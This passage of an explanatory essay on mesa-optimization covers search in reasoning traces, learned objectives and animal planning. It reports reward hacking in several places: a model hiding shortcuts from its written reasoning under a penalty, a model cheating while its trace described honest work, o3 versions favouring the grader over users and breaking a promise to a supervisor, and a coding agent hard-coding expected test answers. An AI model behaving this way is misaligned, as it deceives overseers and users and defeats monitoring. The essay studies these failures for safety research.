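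By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by improving the steps that make up a solution. For example, if a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 1.6 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though none of the steps are new. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which prolonged training solved tasks that the base model failed even with many attempts. Results from short training runs may therefore understate what longer ones add.

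A model may become more accurate on its first attempt because training has amortized the search, so that it goes straight to an answer it once needed many attempts to find. Higher first-attempt accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model searches more. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found signs of both amortization and search. On two visual benchmarks, reasoning models did better because they made fewer logical errors. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, they made more errors than ordinary chat models (51.1% against 41.4%) but recovered from them far more often. Recovery is better evidence of search, because the model has to reject something it has already written.

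Base models may have learned to backtrack by predicting text in which people correct themselves, or from other models' reasoning traces. The first explanation would support Hubinger and colleagues' argument that learning to predict people can teach a network to optimize. Backtracking was rare in base models, and reinforcement learning then made it common.

### Measuring the search in a trace

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Complete reasoning traces were available for 14 of them. Another model, GPT-5, converted each trace into a tree of the moves the playing model considered, the replies it expected and so on.

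Models with larger search trees won more often. One model also won more with its reasoning effort set to high rather than medium, which suggests that the extra search caused the improvement. Winning depended on how many first moves a model considered, not on how far ahead it looked. The models' average maximum depth was 1.8 moves, counting both players, while earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for people.

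To find out which parts of the tree affected the choice, Chen and colleagues assigned each position a value. On the model's own turn, the value of position $s$ is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $h$ scores the position as it stands and $s'$ ranges over the positions that could follow. On the opponent's turn, the minimum replaces the maximum. With $\gamma = 1$ the player relies entirely on looking ahead, and with $\gamma = 0$ it ignores everything after its own next move. The best fit for every model was a $\gamma$ close to zero.

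The researchers then deleted paragraphs from three models' traces and asked for a new move. Without the paragraphs about the chosen move, the models changed their choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs on the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

These models compare candidate moves, so they search, but only about one move ahead. In some turns, a model kept its choice after the relevant paragraphs were removed, so it evidently didn't need them to find the move. Some of the selection may therefore happen in forward passes, or in a heuristic that favors the move from the start.

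The search in reasoning traces is little better guided on harder problems. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on Go problems about whether a group of stones lives or dies. On the easy set, Kimi-K2.5 chose the right first move 52.0% of the time from four options, but only 27.8% when it had to propose the options itself. Bai and colleagues also scored how early each trace reached the right move and how much effort went into wrong ones. Most models looked more like an unguided tree search than like KataGo, a Go program whose search follows a trained network. Much of the models' weakness seems to be in proposing good candidate moves.

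Longer traces did not reliably contain better search. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that frontier models divide their reasoning among similar activities, such as planning, exploring and verifying, but that Astra, an OpenAI model, has much shorter traces and more compact trees. A short trace could mean more efficient search or more computation inside the forward passes.

### Tools, memory and parallel attempts

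Tools let an agent test candidates against something outside the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, reading the results, refining its query and searching again. The model determines what to search for and when to stop, and the search tool only retrieves passages.

Training can improve those decisions. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to assess what it had found and what was still missing. The model beat the best earlier methods by 3.9% on questions that needed one piece of information, and by an average of 35.9% on questions that required combining several. The benefit was largest where the agent had to use one result to choose the next query.

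In other systems, people write the search loop. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods such as Tree-of-Thoughts, in which software keeps a set of unfinished solutions, extends the promising ones and returns to earlier ones when they fail. Practical systems can examine only a few of the possible solutions. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) applies this kind of search to prompts, using software that repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps a tree of the versions. This makes the scaffold an optimizer even though the model's weights don't change.

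More candidates help only if the evaluation is reliable. Suppose one patch in 100 is right, and the tests wrongly pass 2% of the others. Among 100 patches, about three will pass and only one of those will be right. Generating another 100 doesn't improve the odds that a passing patch is right.

An agent with memory can continue a search across sessions. If a coding agent saves its rejected patches to a file, it can resume later without trying them again. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described an architecture that keeps its state between episodes as hypothetical, but a scaffold with a notes file now keeps state in much the same way.

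A search can also run several attempts at once. Google's Deep Think mode generates, evaluates and combines ideas in parallel, and The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google used reinforcement learning to help the model benefit from these ideas. A team of agents can also carry out a search that no member performs alone, for example when one writes patches and another reviews them.

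### Whether this is mesa-optimization

Whether an agent of this kind is a mesa-optimizer depends largely on where its search loop comes from. If a programmer writes a loop that requests 100 patches and keeps the one that passes the most tests, the programmer supplied both the search and the objective. The network only proposes candidates, as AlphaGo's policy network proposes moves, so calling this mesa-optimization would stretch the term.

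When a model writes down alternatives, checks them and drops the bad ones without instructions to do so, training has produced the search procedure. This is true even though the network runs only one forward pass at a time, because DeepSeek's training rewarded whole responses. It therefore selected a policy for writing them, and the search is part of that policy. The Sokoban agent also spreads its search over many steps, but it stores partial results in its memory, while a reasoning model stores them in text. It therefore seems right to call such a model a mesa-optimizer, though Chen's results suggest that its search can be shallow.

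The objective is more complicated because much of it comes from the prompt. A user who asks for passing tests supplies a criterion that the programmers never wrote into training. But the prompt rarely specifies everything, so the coding agent may need some other criterion to judge whether returning the two expected answers directly counts as success. If training rewarded any program that passed its tests, the agent may accept the shortcut. Training therefore shapes the criterion as well as the search, though the learned part of the criterion may or may not form a separate objective.

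Most current agents combine search procedures written by people with search behavior learned in training. In a coding agent, for example, people write the loop that runs the tests and returns the results, while training determines which patches the model tries and when it gives up on one. The more of those decisions the model makes, the less a reader can learn about the optimization from the scaffold's code.

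### What the written trace reveals

A search written out in text is much easier to inspect than one carried out in a model's activations. Anyone can read the three median patches and the reasons given for rejecting two of them. But the four-in-a-row traces contained deep analysis that hardly affected the move, and a trace can leave out considerations that did affect the answer.

In October 2026, Google reported a clear case of a model omitting shortcuts from its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms,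 fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with those the model didn't mention rising from about 11 to 46 and those it mentioned falling from about 89 to 80. The problem had grown, but someone who tracked only the hacking terms would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline in mentions.

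Traces can become misleading even if nobody penalizes particular thoughts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that used a common penalty to keep a model's outputs close to the original model's. The model learned to cheat on its tasks while its trace described an honest attempt to solve them. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

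Some models search without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a looped transformer on multiple-choice questions and tracked the probability it assigned to each answer after every loop. The model typically spread its probability over several answers before settling on one, and in 32% of cases it then switched to another. These reversals raised accuracy by 34%. They resemble backtracking, but a change in probabilities does not show that the model worked out the consequences of each answer.

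A reviewer who checks a coding agent's patch as well as its reasoning trace can catch some shortcuts that the trace doesn't mention, provided they are recognizable in the code. For example, a patch that hard-codes the expected answers for the two test lists is visibly a shortcut.

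## Whether learned optimizers hold a separable objective

A programmer can replace the path finder's test for the exit without changing the rest of the program. If a trained network held its objective in the same way, researchers could find, read and perhaps replace it. But a network can select among plans without having a single part that contains the criterion, as the Sokoban agent does when it chooses between routes.

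### Four ways a delivery robot could hold its objective

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building with 200 rooms. It plans routes on an internal map, and it has learned through training to bring each parcel to the right room quickly.

The robot's network might have a separate component that scores the routes its planner proposes. Each route $p$ gets a score $U(p)$, such as 10 points for reaching the right room minus 1 for every minute, and the robot takes the route with the highest score. If someone edited the component to award the 10 points for reaching the cafeteria instead, the robot would use the same planner to take every parcel there.

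The robot might instead have a pointer, a reference to something outside the planner. The pointer could refer to the input ("the room on the label") or to the robot's model of the world ("wherever the dispatcher wants this parcel"). A new label or a new belief about the dispatcher would then change the robot's destination without changing the pointer.

The objective might instead be a tendency built into the planning process. The planner might extend routes outward from the robot, only toward offices, and take the first route that connects. The robot would deliver parcels by short routes, although no part of it would rate routes by length or quality.

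Finally, the robot might have many local preferences. It might favor routes to the elevator in the lobby, routes that avoid people in a crowded corridor, and charging when it is near a charger. With the same battery level and parcel, it might put charging first on one floor and delivery first on another, so no single ranking of outcomes would explain all its choices.

Of the four robots, a researcher could separate the objective from the planner only in the one with a scoring component and the one with a pointer. All four might behave identically in training.

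### The case for a replaceable target

A robot that always delivers to the same room in a 200-room building can store the best next move from each room in a table of 200 entries. If any room can be the destination, the table needs $200 \times 200 = 40{,}000$ entries. A search procedure that takes the destination as an input needs only one map, however many destinations there are. A network that has to pursue many goals therefore benefits from a search it can reuse with different targets. This extends the argument from task diversity from situations to goals.

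John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) bases a safety proposal called "Just Retarget the Search" on this idea. The proposal assumes that a network has learned a general search process with a replaceable target, and that it has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. Researchers would locate both, then set the concept as the search's target. If this worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, because training would not have to produce the right mesa-objective. People would still have to choose a safe target. Wentworth also expected that researchers would have to repeat the procedure during training, even while the search was only partly formed.

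Wentworth's evidence for retargetable search comes partly from people. Over a couple of years, one acquaintance had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolve neighbors' complaints at a party and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. It's hard to believe that he had a separate learned routine for each job. Wentworth also points out that a good search breaks a problem into subproblems and searches for a solution to each. Even a robot with one ultimate goal needs to be able to change what it searches for, because it may first have to find a way to open a door.

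### Why the target might not come apart from the search

Hubinger and colleagues only assumed that search comes with a coherent objective. Their coauthor Vladimir Mikulik wrote in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that he found the idea of an internal goal intuitively compelling but knew of no good way to make it precise. He read "optimiser" in "mesa-optimiser" as a metaphor for goal-directedness. On this reading, a system that competently pursues the wrong goal is worrying even if it has no separate objective and does not strictly maximize anything.

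Commenters on Wentworth's post objected that the most efficient searches depend on heuristics that suit only one goal. Stockfish, for example, combines tree search with specialized ways of judging whether a position will lead to a win. With a goal about pawns instead, the tree search would still run, but its heuristics and stored endgame results would be useless. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between any two points is a useful estimate of the path length, even though it ignores the walls.

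Both points seem right, for different tasks. The delivery robot's map helps it reach any room, so it would remain competent if given a new destination. A chess program judges positions mostly by how likely they are to lead to a win, so it would play much worse if given a different goal. Separability is then partly a matter of how competent a system remains when its goal changes.

One commenter also asked which part of the system sets the target. If a network keeps calling its search with new subproblems, the commenter argued, its objective lies in whatever chooses them, and retargeting a single call would achieve little. Wentworth answered that researchers should replace only the outermost target and let the search choose its own subproblems. The commenter accepted that a network could work this way but expected trained systems to rely mostly on skills specific to their training tasks. *The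 Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the further difficulty that the concept researchers want to use as the target may exist in the network only in a very fuzzy form.

### A maze agent drawn to cheese and to a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find and edit a goal inside a network. They studied an agent that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 corner of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

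In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and another destination, a simple statistical model that used three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it.

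About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 map-like channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. Replacing the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often drew the agent toward the matching part of the maze.

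The agent therefore has something like a pointer to the cheese. But the edits worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, apparently because the agent still tended to head for that corner. Moving the cheese itself also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network seem to track the cheese too. Replacing the target in these channels would only partly control where the agent went. These experiments also don't establish that the agent compares routes, so they show how a trained network can hold a goal but not necessarily how an optimizer does.

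*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a related result for a language model moving through a grid. Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, including the approximate location of the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

### Goals and preferences in language models

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence for pointers. They gave a 64-layer coding model prompts that listed two to four operations to program, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs represented the next operation before the model began to write it. When they copied these outputs from the model's run on a Python program into its run on a C++ one, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++, so the heads represented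 the operation rather than the particular code.

The model does not seem to carry this goal along as it writes. The goal becomes readable only after layer 40, and passing it from one token to the next would use at least one layer each time, so the model could carry it for at most 24 tokens. Yet the goal persists well beyond 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the goal from the prompt. To test this, they made a larger set of 250 heads read the task description from a different prompt while everything else stayed the same. The model then wrote the other prompt's operation about 94% of the time.

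This is how a pointer to the input should behave. But the goals were steps a user had listed, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would pursue in situations its instructions don't cover.

Other studies have looked for something like a score that a model assigns to outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that probes could predict how much a model preferred an outcome by reading its activations, and were more accurate in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether such a signal affects choices. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict its preferences. They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that the model chose the first task ranged from about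 1% to about 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the change.

By default, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones along the same direction. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the order reversed. The direction therefore seems to represent how good an option is for the character the model is playing. This is the closest of these findings to a scoring component, but it locates only the score. The rule that produces the score could still be spread through the rest of the network.

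*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of neurons whose activity predicts the expected value of a model's current state as it reasons. In reinforcement learning, "value" means a forecast of future reward, as a comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* explains. A model could forecast that it is about to fail without using that forecast to choose its next step, so these neurons do not necessarily encode a mesa-objective.

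If one criterion governed everything a model did, its preferences should affect how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. Each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, fit a single ranking that predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

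Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. They may have doubted the sponsor's promise, but they did not ignore promises altogether, because their work was worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful than when it promised nothing. The result fits preferences specific to each task better than a single criterion applied across tasks. A ranking that predicts what a model chooses when asked may not guide what it does in another task.

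### Whether o3 learned to point at its grader

Mikulik argued that a policy can't have the reward itself as its objective, since it chooses each action without receiving the reward signal. A model that knows about its own training can instead pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in four versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training.

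They changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy of a model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the preference for the grader is

$$R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't}).$$

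A model that ignores both parties should score about zero, and one that follows users should score below zero. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no examples of compliance to imitate. The experimenters kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognize that it was being tested.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less. In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

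| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, as one would expect if the late version held part of its objective as a pointer to a belief. Changing the model's belief about the grader redirected it, much as a new belief about the dispatcher would redirect the robot. A fixed tendency to finish tasks, or a scoring component that always rewarded honesty, would have produced similar figures in both columns.

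The evidence for a pointer is still mostly behavioral, since Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. A model could also pass this test by following a simple learned rule, without any search. The pointer might also serve a further objective. For example, a model could please its grader to avoid modification, and the method can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, in which case the pointer would be one of several local preferences.

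It is also unclear what the pointer refers to. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several closely related things a model might be pursuing. The trend comes from a single training run and was weaker on two of the four main sets of tasks. It did not appear in the similar test on Olmo 3.

Some internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that steering the model against this representation changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. A stronger test would replace the representation of the grader with that of the user. If the model then did what it believed users wanted, across many tasks and as competently as before, that would be strong evidence that it had a replaceable pointer.

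### Observations that would tell the four forms apart

For the delivery robot, the most useful experiment is to teach it that the dispatcher now wants all parcels in the cafeteria, without rewarding it for going there. A robot with a pointer to the dispatcher's wishes will start going to the cafeteria, while one whose scoring component awards points for the room on the label will keep delivering to that room, even though it has learned of the change. If new information doesn't change where the robot goes, researchers can try to edit its network.

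| How the robot holds its objective | What would redirect it to the cafeteria | Effect on the rest of its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring component | One edit to the component | It plans as well as before, in every part of the building |
| Pointer | A new label or belief, or one edit to the pointer | It plans as well as before, in every part of the building |
| Tendency in the planning process | Changes to the way it builds routes | It may also plan worse |
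| Local preferences | A separate edit for each kind of situation | It keeps its old preferences wherever nobody edited them |

A network may combine several forms, as the maze agent combines a pointer to the cheese with a tendency toward the corner. A failed edit is also weak evidence that a network has no separable objective. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped their 122 heads from reading the task, the coding model still wrote most operations correctly because other heads supplied the same information. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

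## Evidence from animals on when evolution favors planning

Natural selection, like gradient descent, searches through possible designs and keeps those that perform well. It has produced both plants, which grow toward light without comparing options, and people, who compare routes to the airport. Biologists can therefore ask which conditions favored flexible minds over fixed responses. They have better evidence about learning than about planning, but an animal can learn from experience without comparing possible futures.

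### When learning pays

The biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that evolution favors learning when conditions differ between generations but stay predictable within a lifetime. An animal could simply inherit the right response if conditions never changed, and its experience wouldn't help it predict them if they changed all the time.

Suppose an insect chooses between orange and pineapple ten times in its life and earns a point for each good choice. One insect inherits a preference for orange and always picks it. Another chooses at random the first time, learns which fruit is good, and picks that fruit the other nine times. Their average scores depend on the environment.

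| Which fruit is good | Inherited preference | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, in every generation | 10 | 9.5 |
| One fruit for a whole lifetime, picked at random each generation | 5 | 9.5 |
| A fruit picked at random before every choice | 5 | 5 |
| Orange at a random 80% of choices, in every generation | 8 | 6.6 |

The learner does better only in the second environment. The average overstates how well the inherited preference does there, because the insect scores 10 in some generations and 0 in others, and a family line that scores 0 once may die out.

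Dunlap and Stephens (2009) turned this idea into a model with two variables. Reliability, $r$, is how often an animal's experience points to the right action. Fixity, $f$, is how often the same action is right. Learning should evolve when

$$r > f.$$

Learning also has costs, so it must bring a larger benefit before evolution favors it. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add that predictions about when learning evolves should include opportunity costs, what the animal could have gained by doing something else.

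### Breeding flies that learn

Comparing living species is a poor test of the theory, because researchers have to guess what past environments were like, as Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) note in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*. Fruit flies produce a new generation about every two weeks, so researchers can set the environment themselves and watch what evolves.

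Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, describes a method for breeding flies that learn better. Flies choose between orange and pineapple jellies for laying eggs. At first, one jelly contains quinine, which is bitter but odorless. Three hours later the flies get fresh jellies without quinine, and the experimenters breed the next generation from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. Which fruit is bitter alternates between generations. The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but every selected population did within two dozen generations. The selected flies were also better at learning to avoid an odor paired with violent shaking, so selection had improved a fairly general ability. However, their larvae competed less well, and the flies had shorter lives.

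Dunlap and Stephens used this method to vary reliability and fixity. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* that after 30 generations the two variables together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. Learning evolved only where experience was more reliable than a fixed preference, as the model predicts. In a second experiment, lasting 40 generations, she varied the reliability of odor and color separately. Flies from environments with reliable odors became better at learning about odors, and the same was true of color, so selection affected what the flies learned about as well as whether they learned.

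The rule $r > f$ does not fit every experiment. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) always bred some populations from eggs laid on the same fruit, after exposing the flies to quinine in the other fruit. A fixed preference would have been right every time, but these flies still evolved better learning. This is probably because they did not start with a perfect inherited preference, so learning helped in the meantime. The rule compares finished strategies, but selection has to build on what has already evolved. Predictions about gradient descent that consider only which network would be best have the same problem.

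Flies given the chance to learn evolved a stronger inherited preference for pineapple than flies without that chance, but a weaker one for orange. Learning can therefore speed up or slow down the evolution of inherited behavior.

Hollis and Guillette, in *Associative Learning in Insects*, question whether learning needs a special explanation. They found learning even in antlion larvae, which mostly sit and wait for prey, and argue that any nervous system can form simple associations. In their view, models like Dunlap and Stephens's may describe when selection overrides learning rather than when selection creates it. The ability to learn would then come partly from the material that selection works with, much as attention layers make it easy for a transformer to implement a step of gradient descent.

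### Seeing farther on land

To plan, an animal also needs information about what lies ahead and time to consider its options. Malcolm MacIver, Lars Schmitz and colleagues (2017) proposed that vertebrates gained both when they began to see through air. Northwestern University's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish Onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017) summarizes their study of 59 fossils from before, during and after the move to land. The average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimeters over 12 million years, before any vertebrates lived fully on land.

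The researchers' simulations suggest that bigger eyes were almost useless underwater, where light does not carry far. An animal that raised its eyes above the surface could see 70 times farther. With larger eyes as well, it could monitor about a million times as much space, since volume grows with the cube of range and its range had grown roughly a hundredfold ($100^3$). One group later returned to the water full-time, and its eyes shrank again.

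Animals that see farther have more time to act. If a predator approaches at 2 meters per second, prey that sees it from 2 meters away has one second, and prey that sees it from 200 meters away has 100 seconds. MacIver and colleagues suggest that this extra time made planning worthwhile.

The fossils are good evidence about eyes but not about planning. Many reptiles also live on land and see well, but there is little evidence that they plan. Seeing far may therefore be necessary for this kind of planning but not sufficient.

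### Planning against habit

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) tested the idea in a simulation. A prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

Some of the prey planned before each move, using tree search to simulate their own moves and the predator's replies, up to a limit that ranged from 1 to 5,000 states. Even 5,000 states covered only about six moves, and safety was at least 14 moves away. Other prey relied on habit, choosing from a list of routes that had worked for the best planners. They favored routes that had succeeded before and followed the chosen one to the end whatever the predator did.

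In open water, prey could see between one and five cells ahead. The farther they could see, the more they benefited from extra planning. But habit did about as well as the best planning at every range, because nearly all successful routes followed the edge of the grid. Once the prey had found this strategy by planning, they could reuse it.

On land, prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. Mugan and MacIver built 200 environments and measured clutter by the entropy of the share $q$ of cells that contain obstacles:

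$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

| Entropy | Cells with obstacles | Successful routes | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | Up to 5% | Much alike | No significant difference |
| 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Varied | Planning clearly better |
| 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | Much alike | No significant difference |

Environments with a medium amount of clutter had open areas alternating with hiding places, somewhat like a savanna. The best route depended on what the predator did, so no stored route was reliable. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away. In the most varied of these environments, planning lost its advantage when Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's vision to five cells or fewer.

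This supports the argument that varied situations favor search when no simple rule handles them and the searcher can predict what will happen. But the comparison is unfair to heuristics because the habit-based prey could not react to the predator at all. A real fish can, and a trained network could learn a rule for which way to move based on where the predator is. Mugan and MacIver did not test such a rule, so their results show that planning beats memorized routes, but not that it beats every heuristic. They also gave the prey a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, which evolution or learning would have had to supply, and did not account for the energy that planning uses.

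Constant planning was also unnecessary. A hybrid that used habit in poorly connected areas, and planned when it entered or crossed well-connected ones, survived about as often as one that always planned. If planning takes a lot of time or energy, selection might favor an animal that plans only occasionally.

### Apes, jays and ravens

Researchers have tested whether live animals prepare for a future need. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let the apes choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and moved them to another room for an hour. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back when they could use it. Two also did so after a night's delay.

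A year later, Raby and colleagues tested western scrub-jays, which store food. On alternate mornings, each bird woke in a room where it got breakfast or in one where it did not. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds nuts to store, and the birds put about three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other. Kabadayi and Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens chose and kept a tool or a token for later use, with delays of up to 17 hours.

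Associative learning could explain some of these results. During training, an animal uses the tool and gets food, so the tool may become attractive in itself. Suppose each success moves the tool's value $w$ a fifth of the way toward the value of the food, which is 1:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.2\,(1 - w).$$

After ten successes the tool is worth 0.89, while an object that never led to food is worth 0. An animal that always picks the most valuable object will choose the tool over a small snack worth 0.3 without thinking about the future. In 2018, Johan Lind showed that a simulated learner of roughly this kind could reproduce much of the pattern in the ape and raven experiments.

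The jays' behavior is harder to explain this way, because nobody had rewarded them for storing food in the room where they had gone hungry. They might tend to store food wherever they have been hungry. In a second experiment, each room provided a different breakfast, and the birds tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it. This is evidence that hunger is not the whole explanation, though a habit of spreading foods around could produce the same choice.

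*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* describes how selection can adapt associative learning to a species' needs. Rats, for example, readily connect sickness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. An animal with well-tuned associations may appear to plan in situations its ancestors often faced.

Recordings of internal activity can help identify planning in animals, as they can in neural networks. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a brain area that represents places, sometimes runs ahead along the possible paths. Mugan and MacIver cite this as a sign of planning. This activity resembles search more closely than saving a tool does, but a recording alone does not show that the rat compares the paths and acts on the result.

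### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution may also favor learning because it cannot store much in a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits. If a brain has $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and naming the target of a connection takes 37 bits, a full wiring list needs

$$10^{11} \times 1{,}000 \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

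about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). It doesn't apply to every animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, which take about 60,000 bits to list, and its genome can hold some 200 million.

The genome of an animal with a large brain therefore has to contain compact rules for growing circuits and adjusting them through experience. This is a strong form of the pressure toward short descriptions. Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) imitated this pressure by compressing the weights of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Networks restored from the compressed weights could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training, and on complex problems the compression helped them transfer to new tasks.

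The genomic bottleneck favors compact rules in general, and such rules can build things other than planners. Spiders build webs without having to learn how, so elaborate fixed behavior also fits in a genome. Gradient descent has no comparable limit, since a network with 70 billion 16-bit weights has room for 1.1 trillion bits, almost 200 times as many as the human genome.

### How far the analogy goes

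In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate their terms. Evolution is the base optimizer, reproductive success is roughly the base objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Brains can do things evolution never selected for, such as building computers. People also pursue their own goals at the expense of reproductive success, for instance when they decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

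The main objection is that evolution selects genomes, while gradient descent sets the weights that do the computing. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that training a network is therefore more like learning during one person's life, and that evolution is closer to choosing the architecture and training method. On this view, the fact that evolution produced brains that learn is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce inside a network.

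The objection is weaker for meta-learning, where the slow training of the weights resembles evolution and the faster learning within each task resembles learning within a lifetime. Even if the objection holds, evolution still shows that a process that selects only on results can produce planners.

Brains can also reuse circuits more easily than ordinary transformers can. A genome can specify a circuit once and have it grow in many places, and a brain can run the circuit repeatedly for years. An ordinary transformer needs a separate copy in each layer, although it can learn the copies one at a time if each is useful on its own. Gradient descent also gets much more detailed feedback than evolution, which gets little more from a whole life than the number of surviving offspring. This feedback could help gradient descent find a search algorithm, or it could improve heuristics so quickly that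 search would add little.

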